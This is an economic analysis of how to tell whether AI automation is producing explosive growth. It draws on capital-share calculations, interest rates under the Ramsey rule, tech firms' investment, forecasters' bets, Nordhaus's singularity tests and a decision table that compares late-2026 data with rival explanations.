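| Steps included | Today's hours | Around the clock, with stops | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
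| Costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Consumption | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. It could double in about a year if it reinvested everything, or in one to two years if it did not. With today's operating hours and normal consumption, growth would be about 26% a year, just short of the threshold for explosive growth.

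The result is similar for other countries. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 industrial countries with a coarser set of tables. Germany had the longest doubling time, at 1.8 years, and the average was 1.3 years after he excluded Ireland and Britain because of problems with their data.

### How far to trust the one-year figure

The largest assumption is full automation. The person who cross-posted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), remarked that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) has the same limitation because it also assumes a schedule for automation, which it describes as the largest uncertainty.

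Binder argues persuasively that limits on mining and the time needed for construction would not, on their own, hold a fully automated economy to ordinary growth. But he goes too far in arguing that a forecast of slow growth is implicitly a forecast that full automation will not happen. Regulation or a lack of buyers could keep factories from multiplying even with full automation.

Output could surge even if a few tasks still needed people, as it could with other weak links. If 5% of today's work still needed people and a constant workforce moved to it entirely, output could grow twentyfold before a shortage of workers held it back. That would take about five years at a growth rate of 0.59 a year. Growth could therefore speed up before the adjusted capital share for machinery or electronics reached 100%, but that share would first have to rise a long way.

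Binder's treatment of energy looks optimistic. His doubling of extraction costs is meant to cover both poorer ores and the replacement of fossil fuels, and he calculates that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves. But when he models a grid that runs entirely on solar power with four-hour batteries, at projected 2030 costs, growth before construction delays falls from 0.70 in the main calculation to 0.45. With the same delays as before, output would double in roughly 21 months instead of 14. With nuclear power, growth before delays is 0.50.

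The cost of computing is also very uncertain, because Binder's figure depends on an estimate of how much computation matches a human brain, and plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude. If robots and computing both cost ten times what he assumes, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.46, but a tenfold increase covers only part of the range for computing. The same increase would put the price of a robot at $300,000, close to what humanoid robots cost now.

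Some inputs may not scale with the rest. Binder finds that iron is abundant, and that aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Dysprosium, a rare metal in heat-resistant magnets, is harder to scale up. In an economy five times as large, mining a tonne of it would take about four times as much capital, and the main substitute magnets are far weaker. The tables also treat a dollar of chipmaking equipment much like a dollar of any other machinery, so they cannot show whether more spending would shorten the long waits for the most specialised machines.

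Assuming that production methods stay as they are today lowers the estimate of the maximum rate. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines two changes that would raise it. Companies could stop paying for buildings and services that exist only for human workers, and average plants could catch up with the best ones.

The one-year figure also applies to an economy that has already changed its mix of industries, a shift Binder expects to take several years. In the fastest-growing mix, construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1% and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Data centres account for only 0.5%. A boom confined to data centres is therefore a poor sign of self-reproducing capital. A better sign would be a boom in machine tools, steel and factory construction, with few extra workers in any of them.

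### Energy, robots and chips

Physical quantities provide a check that does not depend on who receives the income. With today's methods, an economy that doubled every 14 months would need about 80% more energy each year. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that growth in primary energy consumption, which includes fuel as well as electricity, was fluctuating around its historical average, while growth in electricity generation was slightly above average. New data centres can raise electricity use even if people build everything in them, so the above-average growth in electricity generation is weak evidence that capital is reproducing itself.

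The number of robots is growing faster than the economy, but far more slowly than in these models. According to Davidson and Hadshar's *The industrial explosion* (2025), the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, which is growth of about 12% a year. They tentatively estimate that self-replicating robots could double in about a year with current physical technology, provided AI supplied plenty of cognitive labour. A fall in the doubling time from six years to three and then to one and a half would be much stronger evidence than a single year of record sales.

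The Lab reports that information-processing equipment's share of US business equipment has recovered to a level last seen in the early 2000s. That share is measured in current prices, so it can rise because chips are scarce and expensive. A test should compare the number of chips produced, and what they can do, with the hours people work to produce them.

### Profits that look like automation

High prices can distort the adjusted capital share in the same way. Suppose a shortage raises the price of the $100 chip to $150 while wages and payments to suppliers stay the same. The maker's owners now keep $90, and the adjusted share rises from 60% to 110/150, or 73%, even though the same people are doing the same work. The share would also reach 73% if the price stayed at $100 and the maker replaced two-thirds of its workers with machines.

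Official figures cannot separate the normal return to capital from extra profit. Samuels and Senel rely on accounts that assume firms earn no profit beyond the normal cost of capital, so any extra profit counts as a payment to capital. The version they used also assigns all taxes to capital.

Leaving out imports can also distort the adjusted share. If all the chip maker's suppliers were abroad and statisticians left them out, the share for the same $100 chip would be 40/60, or 67%, even though nobody had changed how they made it.

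Large profits on AI chips should raise the share for electronics, so the flat reading is some evidence against widespread automation there. But the reading may be out of date, because Samuels and Senel's data, published in January 2026, end in 2023. Any measure that relies on detailed industry accounts will have a similar delay.

A statistical office could add up the hours of human work needed to make a chip, a robot or a megawatt of generating capacity, including the hours at every supplier and the hours spent building the machines used in production. Automation would reduce this total, but a price rise, which can increase profits, would not change it. If the total halved every few years for machinery, metals and construction as well as electronics, capital would be getting close to reproducing itself without workers, whatever happened to profits.

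## Reading interest rates, investment and forecasts

Detailed industry accounts can be years out of date, but bond prices change every trading day and depend on what buyers expect over the coming decades. A dollar that arrives in ten years is worth less to people who expect to be rich by then, so they want a higher yield to lend. Companies that build data centres also commit large sums based on what they expect. Bond yields and investment plans can therefore reveal expectations of a growth surge before it appears in GDP, but those expectations may be wrong.

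### How expected growth raises interest rates

Suppose a household consumes C₀ this year and expects to consume C₁ next year. An extra dollar is worth half as much to it when it consumes twice as much, so the dollar's value is 1/C. Lending a dollar costs the household 1/C₀ now. Next year it gets back 1 + r dollars after inflation, each worth 1/C₁, but impatience at the rate ρ makes next year's benefits count for less. The household is indifferent between lending and spending when

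1/C₀ = (1 + r) / ((1 + ρ)·C₁)

Rearranging gives 1 + r = (1 + ρ)·C₁/C₀, which is close to

r = ρ + g

where r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth of consumption. At any lower rate, people who expect to be richer would rather borrow than save, and lenders could charge more.

The general version is r = ρ + η·g, which economists call the Ramsey rule. The constant η is larger when people are less willing to let their consumption vary from year to year.

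With ρ at 1% and η at one, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% moves the real rate from 3% to 11%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use the same values to show that 30% growth would push the rate to 31%. Their range for people's willingness to shift consumption puts η between 0.5 and 5. Even at 0.5, a rise in growth from 2% to 10% would move the rate from 2% to 6%.

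A small chance of explosive growth raises interest rates much less than certainty would. If everyone expected growth of 2% for seven years and 30% for the next three, the ten-year real yield would be about 11.4%. If they gave that path only a 20% chance and otherwise expected 2% throughout, the yield would be about 4.2%, because bonds are worth most in the outcomes where people stay poorer.

Fear of catastrophe also raises rates, since people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. A 5% yearly risk of extinction has the same effect as discounting the future by an extra five percentage points a year, and would lift the rate from 3% to about 8%. A high real rate could therefore mean investors expect either a boom or a disaster, while a low one is evidence that they expect neither. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a 2023 blog post, real rates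 on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly underestimating it.

### Evidence for the rule, and exceptions to it

Earlier researchers mostly estimated real rates by subtracting a statistical guess at inflation from ordinary bond yields. Chow and colleagues instead used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. In data from the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the following decade or longer. They also used professional forecasts of inflation and growth for 89 countries and, after correcting for default risk, again found that real rates rise with expected growth.

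This is decent evidence for the direction of the effect. But overlapping ten-year periods provide few independent observations, and none of these countries faced anything like 30% growth. The rule also concerns long-term rates. Over a year or two, a central bank can raise real rates and slow the economy, which reverses the relationship.

Chow and colleagues acknowledge exceptions. Growth can lower the safe rate if it is very uncertain or benefits some people at others' expense. Faster growth may not reduce saving at all if new goods keep extra income valuable, or if people care only about being richer than their neighbours.

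Interest rates could depend heavily on who gains from AI. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) gives the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Workers who fear losing their wages to machines have good reason to save more, even if the economy is about to boom.

Andrews and Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that long-term US bond yields fell on average around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks, contrary to what the simple rule suggests. Yields on inflation-protected bonds did the same. In their simple model, this means that investors lowered their growth forecasts, came to see extreme outcomes as less likely, or both. In any of these cases, it is harder to treat a rising yield as a sign of optimism about AI.

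### What the bond market shows in late 2026

The US government's ten-year inflation-protected bonds yielded 2.91% on 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026) and 2.95% four days later (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). If impatience is 1% and η is one, a yield of 2.9% implies expected growth of about 1.9% a year, roughly the historical rate.

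Vizer (2026), in *10-Year Treasury Yield History*, finds that the yield on ordinary ten-year bonds rose by 0.90 percentage points over the past year, all of it in the real (inflation-adjusted) part. If faster expected growth explained the whole rise, investors would now expect people to be about 9% richer in ten years than they expected a year ago. That would be a large change in outlook, but other causes could produce the same rise.

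A government that sells more bonds has to offer a higher yield to attract enough buyers, even if nobody expects faster growth. Borrowing by AI companies has a similar effect. The podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) discusses whether more than $10 trillion of AI investment by the end of the decade could raise interest rates enough to bankrupt some countries. Rates would then rise because of the current cost of AI, whether or not the investment pays off.

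**Inflation risk.** Ordinary bonds pay a fixed number of dollars, so fear of inflation raises their yields. Inflation-protected bonds remove most of this problem. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) uses them to show that the rise in yields between late February and September was mostly a rise in real yields. But real yields also rise for a while when a central bank raises interest rates to fight inflation.

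The gap between short and long yields is a partial check on whether investors expect a take-off. If they expected growth to take off in the 2030s, long-term yields should be well above short-term ones. In early December the ordinary ten-year bond yielded 5.07%, 0.21 percentage points more than the two-year bond. That fits tight monetary policy better than it fits a take-off several years away.

Short-term movements in real yields deserve little weight. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92% between 6 and 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). If growth expectations alone explained that rise, investors would have raised their expected growth rate for the next decade by 0.3 points in ten days.

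### What the spending of five firms implies

The investment data are more dramatic. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| Year | Capital spending, $ billion | As a share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 226 | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 381 | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 2.4% |
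| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 3.4% |

The shares are approximate because the firms also build outside the US. For comparison, telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. None of the five had issued formal plans for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's investment from contracts and other disclosures. The estimate does not look too high, since Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reported in December that the big cloud companies plan to spend $500 billion more than in 2026.

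Wachter and Wachter ask how productive AI would have to be for this spending to make sense. In their model, the AI sector's output is

Y = z^(1−α)·K^α

where z is the sector's productivity, K is its capital and α is one third. A firm keeps adding capital until another dollar of it earns just enough to cover wear and the return investors require. If neither of those changes, the best amount of capital is proportional to z. A firm that wants three times the capital must therefore believe that productivity has tripled.

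The calibration takes a few lines:

1. AI capital wears out at 25% a year. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment, the stock was 155/0.25 = $620 billion.
2. Spending over 2024–2027 comes to $2,452 billion, or 3.95 times that stock.
3. If the desired stock is m times the old one, firms have to buy the extra m − 1, replace a quarter of the old stock in the first year and replace a quarter of the new stock in each of the next three. The total is 1.75m − 0.75.
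4. Setting this equal to 3.95 gives m = 2.7.

The investment pays off only if the AI sector's productivity has risen about 2.7-fold. In the model, the sector makes up 3.1% of output before the boom, so that rise adds only about 5% to GDP.

To look beyond 2027, Wachter and Wachter allow for two more booms of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a 50% chance.

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | Added to GDP by 2030 | AI share of output |
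|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2% | 39% |

Even the scenario Wachter and Wachter call "singularity" adds an average of only 8.3 percentage points to annual growth, which is well short of explosive growth. Only the moderate scenario follows from the investment data. Averaging the three scenarios gives about 26%, but most of that comes from assumed probabilities of 50%, which they chose to represent maximum uncertainty rather than inferring them from spending.

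After 2030, they set the chance of a boom at 4% a year, which implies growth of about 7% a year in the very long run. The 7% comes from share prices. The US stock market pays dividends of about 1% of its value, so if investors require a real return of 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by 7% a year. A stock-market bubble could also produce a dividend yield this low, but the assumed 8% return affects the estimate more. If share prices fell by a third, the calculation would give growth of about 6.4%, whereas assuming a required return of 6% would give 5%.

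The model also weakens the interest-rate argument against a boom. With moderately cautious investors, the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because uncertainty about AI makes safe bonds more attractive. Faster growth would also make government debt easier to repay, which could lower the yield investors demand from the US government by a further 0.2 to 0.4 points. A yield of 2.9% is therefore strong evidence that investors do not confidently expect explosive growth, but only weak evidence against a smaller or less certain boom.

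### Firms may be wrong, or racing one another

Investment spending shows what managers believe, but Wachter and Wachter say it does not establish that the boom has happened. In the late 1990s, telecommunications firms laid far more optical fibre than their customers turned out to need. A stock-market bubble would make such a mistake more likely, because firms with overpriced shares can raise money cheaply and face little pressure to justify each project. Investment and share prices would then rise together without either confirming that the other was justified.

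Firms may also overspend because each hopes to win the whole market. Suppose the winner will earn $1 trillion and each of five firms thinks it has a 40% chance of winning. Each would be willing to spend up to $400 billion, so together they could spend $2 trillion competing for $1 trillion.

Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating the calculation for each firm as if it would be the only survivor. The productivity gain needed to justify its spending is 2.0-fold for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. This shows that the total does not depend on one reckless firm, but it does not address the worry about racing. In the example, each of the five firms' spending looks justified by the odds it gives itself, even though those odds add up to 200%.

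Amazon's spending includes warehouses, and some of the other firms' spending in 2022 also had little to do with AI, but this barely changes the estimated effect on GDP. If half of the $155 billion was unrelated to AI and continued at the same level, the required productivity gain would rise to about 4.4-fold, but it would apply to a sector half the size, so the effect on GDP would still be about 5%.

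Spending could also understate what firms expect. Cautious managers might hold back, and firms with market power might build less to keep prices high.

If no further boom arrives, AI investment in the model should settle at about $441 billion a year, less than half the 2027 estimate. If spending instead stays above $1 trillion and customers' payments cover it without new borrowing, the firms were probably right to expect more than the moderate scenario.

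### What forecasters expect, and what they bet

Macroeconomists in the FT-Booth survey of 30 November 2026, which Econbrowser describes, mostly expected ordinary growth to continue. Their most common answer for when the next recession would start was 2029 or later, and they named a collapse in AI-related spending as its most likely cause. The survey covers only the next few years, so it provides little evidence about the 2030s.

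In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, about four in five respondents in each group thought the world would have changed little by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026).

People close to AI development expect far faster growth. Moll and Imas cite forecasts of 10–15% a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 30% or more from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. Such forecasters know the technology well, but many also profit from optimism about it, and they lose little if their forecasts are wrong.

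Forecasters have more money to lose from being wrong when they bet on their forecasts. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of the wager on US growth that Moll and others agreed in August. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen stake $60,000 in total on fast growth, against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho (Imas is not a party). The fast-growth side wins if real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached at least a year earlier. Comparing with the earlier peak ensures that a rebound from a recession does not count as fast growth. The population figure counts only humans, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

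The odds are 4:1, so the fast-growth side gains on average if the chance of such a year exceeds 20%. Five people who disagree about the probability could have settled on many different odds, so the 20% figure is not a consensus forecast. The fast-growth side may also need to believe the chance is somewhat above 20%, because it wins only if most people are richer and an extra dollar matters less. The growth threshold is high enough that the 15.4% growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario would fall within the margin that the contract treats as a close call.

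In a separate wager, the economist Bryan Caplan applies the 30% threshold to the whole world, betting that output will not exceed 130% of its previous yearly peak in any year before 2043. On Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024), 43 forecasters gave him an 85% chance of winning as of September 2025, which leaves about 15% for explosive growth. That forecast predates most of the AI progress on Clark's list, so a newer one would be more useful.

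## Combining the indicators into a verdict

In late 2026, AI investment is booming and labour's share of income is at a record low, but output per hour is growing at close to its average rate since 1947. A writer could defend almost any verdict by choosing among these indicators. It is fairer to choose the indicators and scoring rules before the data arrive, and then check what other causes could have produced the same scores.

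### Nordhaus's model and six tests

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity*, proposed a method of this kind. He revised the paper in 2017 and published it in a journal in 2021, and in each version he concluded that the singularity is not near.

His model has two inputs. One is information capital, which improves quickly, and the other is everything else, which he groups together as labour. With a constant elasticity σ between them, income shares follow

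capital share / labour share = constant × (effective capital / labour)^((σ−1)/σ)

Effective capital measures both the number of machines and their quality. Nordhaus's example uses a σ of 1.25, which makes the exponent 0.2. If effective capital grows by 10% a year relative to labour, the ratio of capital income to labour income grows by only about 2% a year. For capital's share of income to rise from 40% to 90%, that ratio must rise 13.5-fold, from 0.67 to 9, which would take about 130 years.

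Nordhaus's own simulation is faster because the 10% covers only improvements in quality, and the number of machines also grows. If it grew by 6% a year, the same change would take about 80 years. Faster economic growth then funds still more machines, and in the simulation growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. It passes 20% a year, Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity, at about the time capital's share passes 80%. Wages also rise, by 200% a year in year 80, although workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero. In this model, rising wages would therefore not be evidence against a singularity.

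The wait is long largely because of the assumed 10%. Suppose AI capital earns 1% of income today, other capital 39% and workers 60%, and effective AI capital triples every year. With σ still at 1.25, AI capital would add 20 percentage points to yearly growth after about 14 years. It would then earn about 18% of income, and workers would still receive half. An 80% capital share would therefore come far too late to serve as a warning. These results require an elasticity above one. At 0.59, the pre-2019 estimate for labour and digital equipment, AI's share of income would shrink.

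Nordhaus also looked for acceleration on the demand side, where growth would speed up if people spent a growing share of their budgets on goods that were rapidly getting cheaper. In data on 89 kinds of consumer spending since 1929, budgets shifted away from those goods instead, but this slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

His six tests concern production.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's finding in 2017 | When growth might pass 20% |
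|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Unclear, close to one | – |
| Productivity growth rising | No, TFP grew by 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | – |
| Capital's share of income rising | Yes, by about half a point a year since 2000 | Around 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | No, the ratio had slowly fallen since 1960 | – |
| Information capital's share of all capital rising | Yes, slowly | More than 100 years away |
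| Hidden gains from information technology raising TFP in other industries | No | – |

The projected date for the capital share to reach 80% has hardly moved since. In the third quarter of 2026, income other than pay was 47.3% of nonfarm business output. At Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 points a year, it would reach 80% in about 70 years, in the mid-2090s. Information capital, such as software, started much lower, at 6 or 7% of the capital stock when Nordhaus first ran the tests, according to Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy*.

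In *Failed Singularity Model*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that the data rejected four of the six predictions and that the best estimates of the elasticity were below one. He thought the paper set a good standard and asked whether anyone could find a simple economic model of a singularity that fitted the data better.

Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model reproduces US growth since 1950 with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, yet growth in it can still explode once machines have taken over nearly all tasks. If that model is right, an economy could fail Nordhaus's elasticity test until shortly before it took off. His negative results were therefore good evidence that a take-off had not begun by 2014, but much weaker evidence about how far away it was.

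*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) notes that Nordhaus did not distinguish growth that keeps rising forever from output that becomes infinite by a particular date. The distinction hardly matters for measurement, since growth would pass 20% on both paths.

### How Stanford's tracker scores twelve series

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab adapted this approach for its monthly Transformation Tracker, which uses three of Nordhaus's six tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital.

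The Lab dropped the elasticity test because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could rise or fall. Some kinds of capital may multiply before automation raises output much, which would push the ratio up. But in the Y = c·A·K economy the ratio is 1/(c·A), which falls as technology improves. Nordhaus's negative result on this test is therefore weak evidence against a singularity.

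The third omission is productivity that official accounts miss, which no regular series tracks. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab plans to fill this gap by asking people in surveys how much money they would accept to give up a product. It reports that the value users placed on generative AI fell slightly between March and July 2026, after rising over the previous eight months.

In place of the dropped tests, the Lab added output growth, real interest rates, energy use and the network-adjusted capital shares. It scores each of the 12 series as follows:

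1. Express the series so that a rise points towards transformation. Shares become the logarithm of p/(1−p), so that simulated values cannot fall below zero or exceed 100%.
2. Fit a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, together with a model of how long departures from the trend tend to last.
3. Simulate many alternative histories and refit the trend to each, to allow for errors in estimating it.
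4. Simulate what the series would do after 2019 if it fluctuated around the trend's 2010 level.
5. Compare the latest one-year average with the simulated range. At or above the 95th percentile it counts as strong evidence, and from the 80th to the 95th as mild. At or below the 20th it counts as contradictory, and anything else is neutral.

| Score on 1 July 2026 | Series |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business fixed assets |
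| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; information-processing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, TFP and output per hour; adjusted capital share for electronics; highest adjusted capital share in any sector; growth in primary energy use |

None of the 12 indicators scored as contradictory. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's first research note scored two as strong, three as mild and seven as neutral for May. Only the real interest rate has changed category since. It was still neutral in the Lab's June version, called Takeoff Tracker, and the Lab described it in both months as elevated but not decisively outside the historical range. In November the Lab still saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

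### What six high scores out of twelve are worth

If nothing had changed since 2010, each series would have a 20% chance of scoring mild or strong. If the series were also independent, six or more of the 12 would do so only about 2% of the time. Taken at face value, the July scores look like fairly good evidence that something has changed.

But the 12 series are not independent. Two include software in the numerator, two are adjusted capital shares, and output growth feeds into both productivity series. If the 12 moved in four blocks of three, six high scores would require only two high blocks, which would happen by chance about 18% of the time.

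The choice of 2010 as the centre matters even more. Suppose a share rose by 0.3 points a year from 1997 to 2019, with random departures from the trend of about one point, and then kept rising at the same rate. By 2026 it would be 4.8 points above its 2010 level, well beyond the 95th percentile, and would score as strong evidence. Compared with the old trend extended to 2026, it would not be unusual.

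Both series with strong scores fit this description. The Lab describes each as continuing its historical upward trend "without signs of abatement". It chose the 2010 centre because it treats a persistent trend as evidence. This is defensible, since capital's share in Nordhaus's simulation rises for decades before growth takes off. But a trend that began before modern AI cannot show that AI has changed the economy. Four of the other ten series have high scores, which would happen by chance about 12% of the time even if the series were independent.

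The scores also measure how unusual a reading is, not how close it is to explosive growth. If yearly output growth normally varied around 2.3% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, growth of 4.8% would produce a strong score. With 12 independent series, the chance that at least one would score strong in any given month is 46%, so a single strong score should not make headlines.

A second score for each series, based on the old trend extended to the present, would be a useful addition. A high score on both would show that the series had reached an unusual level and departed from its earlier path. The tracker would still give a late warning, because the Lab deliberately leaves out leading indicators such as the cost of machine labour.

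### How long acceleration must run before anyone can tell

Even an ideal observer needs time to distinguish accelerating growth from steady growth. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long this takes in a model of automated AI research.

In the model, progress consists of separate ideas that arrive at random times, and each raises AI capability by the same fraction h. If growth is steady, the average wait between ideas stays the same. If growth is accelerating, each idea raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by

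ℓ = (λ−β)·ln(1+h)

where λ and β are the exponents from the research equation. The observer sees n waiting times and then decides once which kind of growth produced them. To keep the risk of error at 5% either way, the number of ideas needed is roughly

n ≈ 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

when ℓ is small. The power of two-thirds arises because the gap between the two cases widens with every idea. After k ideas the logarithm of the arrival rate has moved by k·ℓ, and the evidence in the next waiting time is proportional to the square of that. The total after n ideas is proportional to ℓ²·n³, and it has to reach a fixed amount.

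For an illustration, Li and colleagues set λ−β at 0.39 and start capability on a path that would double it about every 4.5 months.

| Each idea raises capability by | Ideas needed | Total rise in capability by then | Average months elapsed | Average months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% | 5 | 100,000-fold | 24.9 | 0.3 |

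The last column shows the number of months until capability becomes infinite in the model. The observer finds out with most of the time still left if progress comes in many small steps, but only near the end if it comes in a few large ones.

Real observers have less information than this one, who knows the steady rate of progress, how strong the acceleration would be and when it would start. Li and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that an observer who did not know the steady rate would need about 1.6 times as many ideas. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of ideas would be enough.

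It is also unclear what to count as an idea. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, but these were not 722 ideas, and the company withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later. The result also doesn't cover someone who checks the data every month, because repeated checks produce more false alarms.

Li and colleagues also examine the delay between finding an idea and using it. In their main model of delays, any fixed delay, however short, prevents capability from becoming infinite, which supports Ord's point about generation times. Progress is still extremely fast. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of capability doubles about every six months.

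The same reasoning gives a rough answer for GDP. Suppose yearly growth fluctuates around its average with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the average then rises by d percentage points. An observer who knows the old average and the size of the possible rise needs about 43/d² years of data to tell whether the rise has happened, with the same 5% risk of error.

| Rise in average growth | Years of data needed |
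|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 173 |
| 2 points | 11 |
| 3 points | 5 |
| 5 points | 2 |

In Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030, too little to detect from GDP alone within a lifetime. In their extreme scenario, growth rises by about 13 points, which one year of data would be enough to detect.

Slow acceleration is hardest to detect. In the earlier example where growth starts at 2% and output becomes infinite in year 50, the observer would need about 29 years of data to detect the acceleration. By then growth would be 4.8%, and 21 years would remain before year 50.

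A more direct test is whether the growth rate is rising. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes estimating the slope of the logarithm of the speed of improvement against the logarithm of the level already reached, over a moving window of time. Steady exponential growth gives a slope of one, because doubling the level doubles the yearly gain. If doubling the level raises the yearly gain 2.2-fold, the slope is 1.14 and the growth rate is rising. The test is met only if the slope exceeds one by more than the statistical error and physical limits are not about to stop the process. This is a reasonable test for software efficiency, but a few years of GDP data would give a slope with a very large error.

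Dates estimated from such curves deserve even less trust. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) concludes that statistical error makes a reliable date almost impossible to obtain. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population. They wrongly predicted that the population would become infinite on a specific date, which Li and colleagues give as Friday, 13 November 2026.

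### The decision table

A reading helps to decide between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. The table compares copyable labour with three ordinary explanations for the data. Its columns list the signs from left to right in the order they should move if copyable labour is taking hold. Investment comes first because companies build ahead of demand. Machine work must then become cheaper than a wage in more and more occupations. Output per hour rises after firms have reorganised, and can do so well before labour's share of income falls far. Machines that can be made with almost no human work come last.

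| | Investment and real interest rates | Cost per accepted task | Cost of teaching machines a new occupation | Output per hour | Labour's share of income | Human hours needed to make machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyable labour takes hold | Rise, and customers' payments cover the spending | Falls below the wage in most occupations | Keeps falling | Grows by 4% or more for years, including in industries that use AI | Falls by a point or more a year, first in industries that use AI | Halve every few years |
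| Ordinary technology boom | Rise, then level off | Falls below the wage for some tasks | Falls for easy occupations, then stalls | Grows by about 3% for up to a decade or two | Changes little | Fall slowly |
| Investment bubble | Investment soars, then collapses | Looks low while investors cover losses, then rises | No steady trend | Rises briefly, if at all | May dip while profits are high, then recovers | No clear change |
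| Income shifts to profits | Investment lags behind profits | No link | No link | No clear change | Moves first, as profit margins widen | No change |
| Reading in late 2026 | Five firms' spending about 2.4% of GDP; ten-year real yield 2.9% | Below the wage for some easily checked work; 16.1% of freelance projects accepted | No series yet | Up 2.4% over a year | 52.7%, a record low | No series; capital share for electronics flat |

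The late-2026 readings fit an ordinary technology boom best. Investment has risen a lot and machine work has become cheap for some tasks, but no indicator further to the right has clearly changed because of AI. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve found much the same. Investment in data centres had surged, and strong demand had pushed up the prices of direct inputs such as memory chips. Software had also become more expensive, perhaps partly because it now included AI features. Together these price rises were large enough to raise headline inflation, but most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

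A bubble remains possible until customers' payments show whether the spending was justified. Wider profit margins probably explain part of the low labour share, and they could lower it in either a boom or a bubble.

These data should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether copyable labour is taking hold. Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance of copyable labour and an 80% chance of an ordinary boom. The surge in investment is equally likely in both cases, so it doesn't change the odds. Suppose also that a record-low labour share has a 60% chance in the early years of copyable labour and a 50% chance in an ordinary boom, and that productivity growth as low as 2.4% has a 50% chance in the first case and a 70% chance in the second. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 4 by 0.6/0.5 and by 0.5/0.7 lowers the chance of copyable labour to about 18%.

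These probabilities are illustrative, but other reasonable choices would also leave the estimate near its starting point. Evidence from further along the sequence could change it a lot. If four years of 4% productivity growth were ten times as likely under copyable labour as in an ordinary boom, they would raise the estimate from 20% to about 71%.

Employment may provide earlier evidence if change comes quickly. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed by 2030, whereas in the modest one AI raises the unemployment rate by a tenth of a percentage point. A recession could also cause job losses as large as those in the extreme scenario, so they would be evidence of copyable labour only if output kept growing and employers' costs per accepted task had fallen below the wage the lost jobs had paid.
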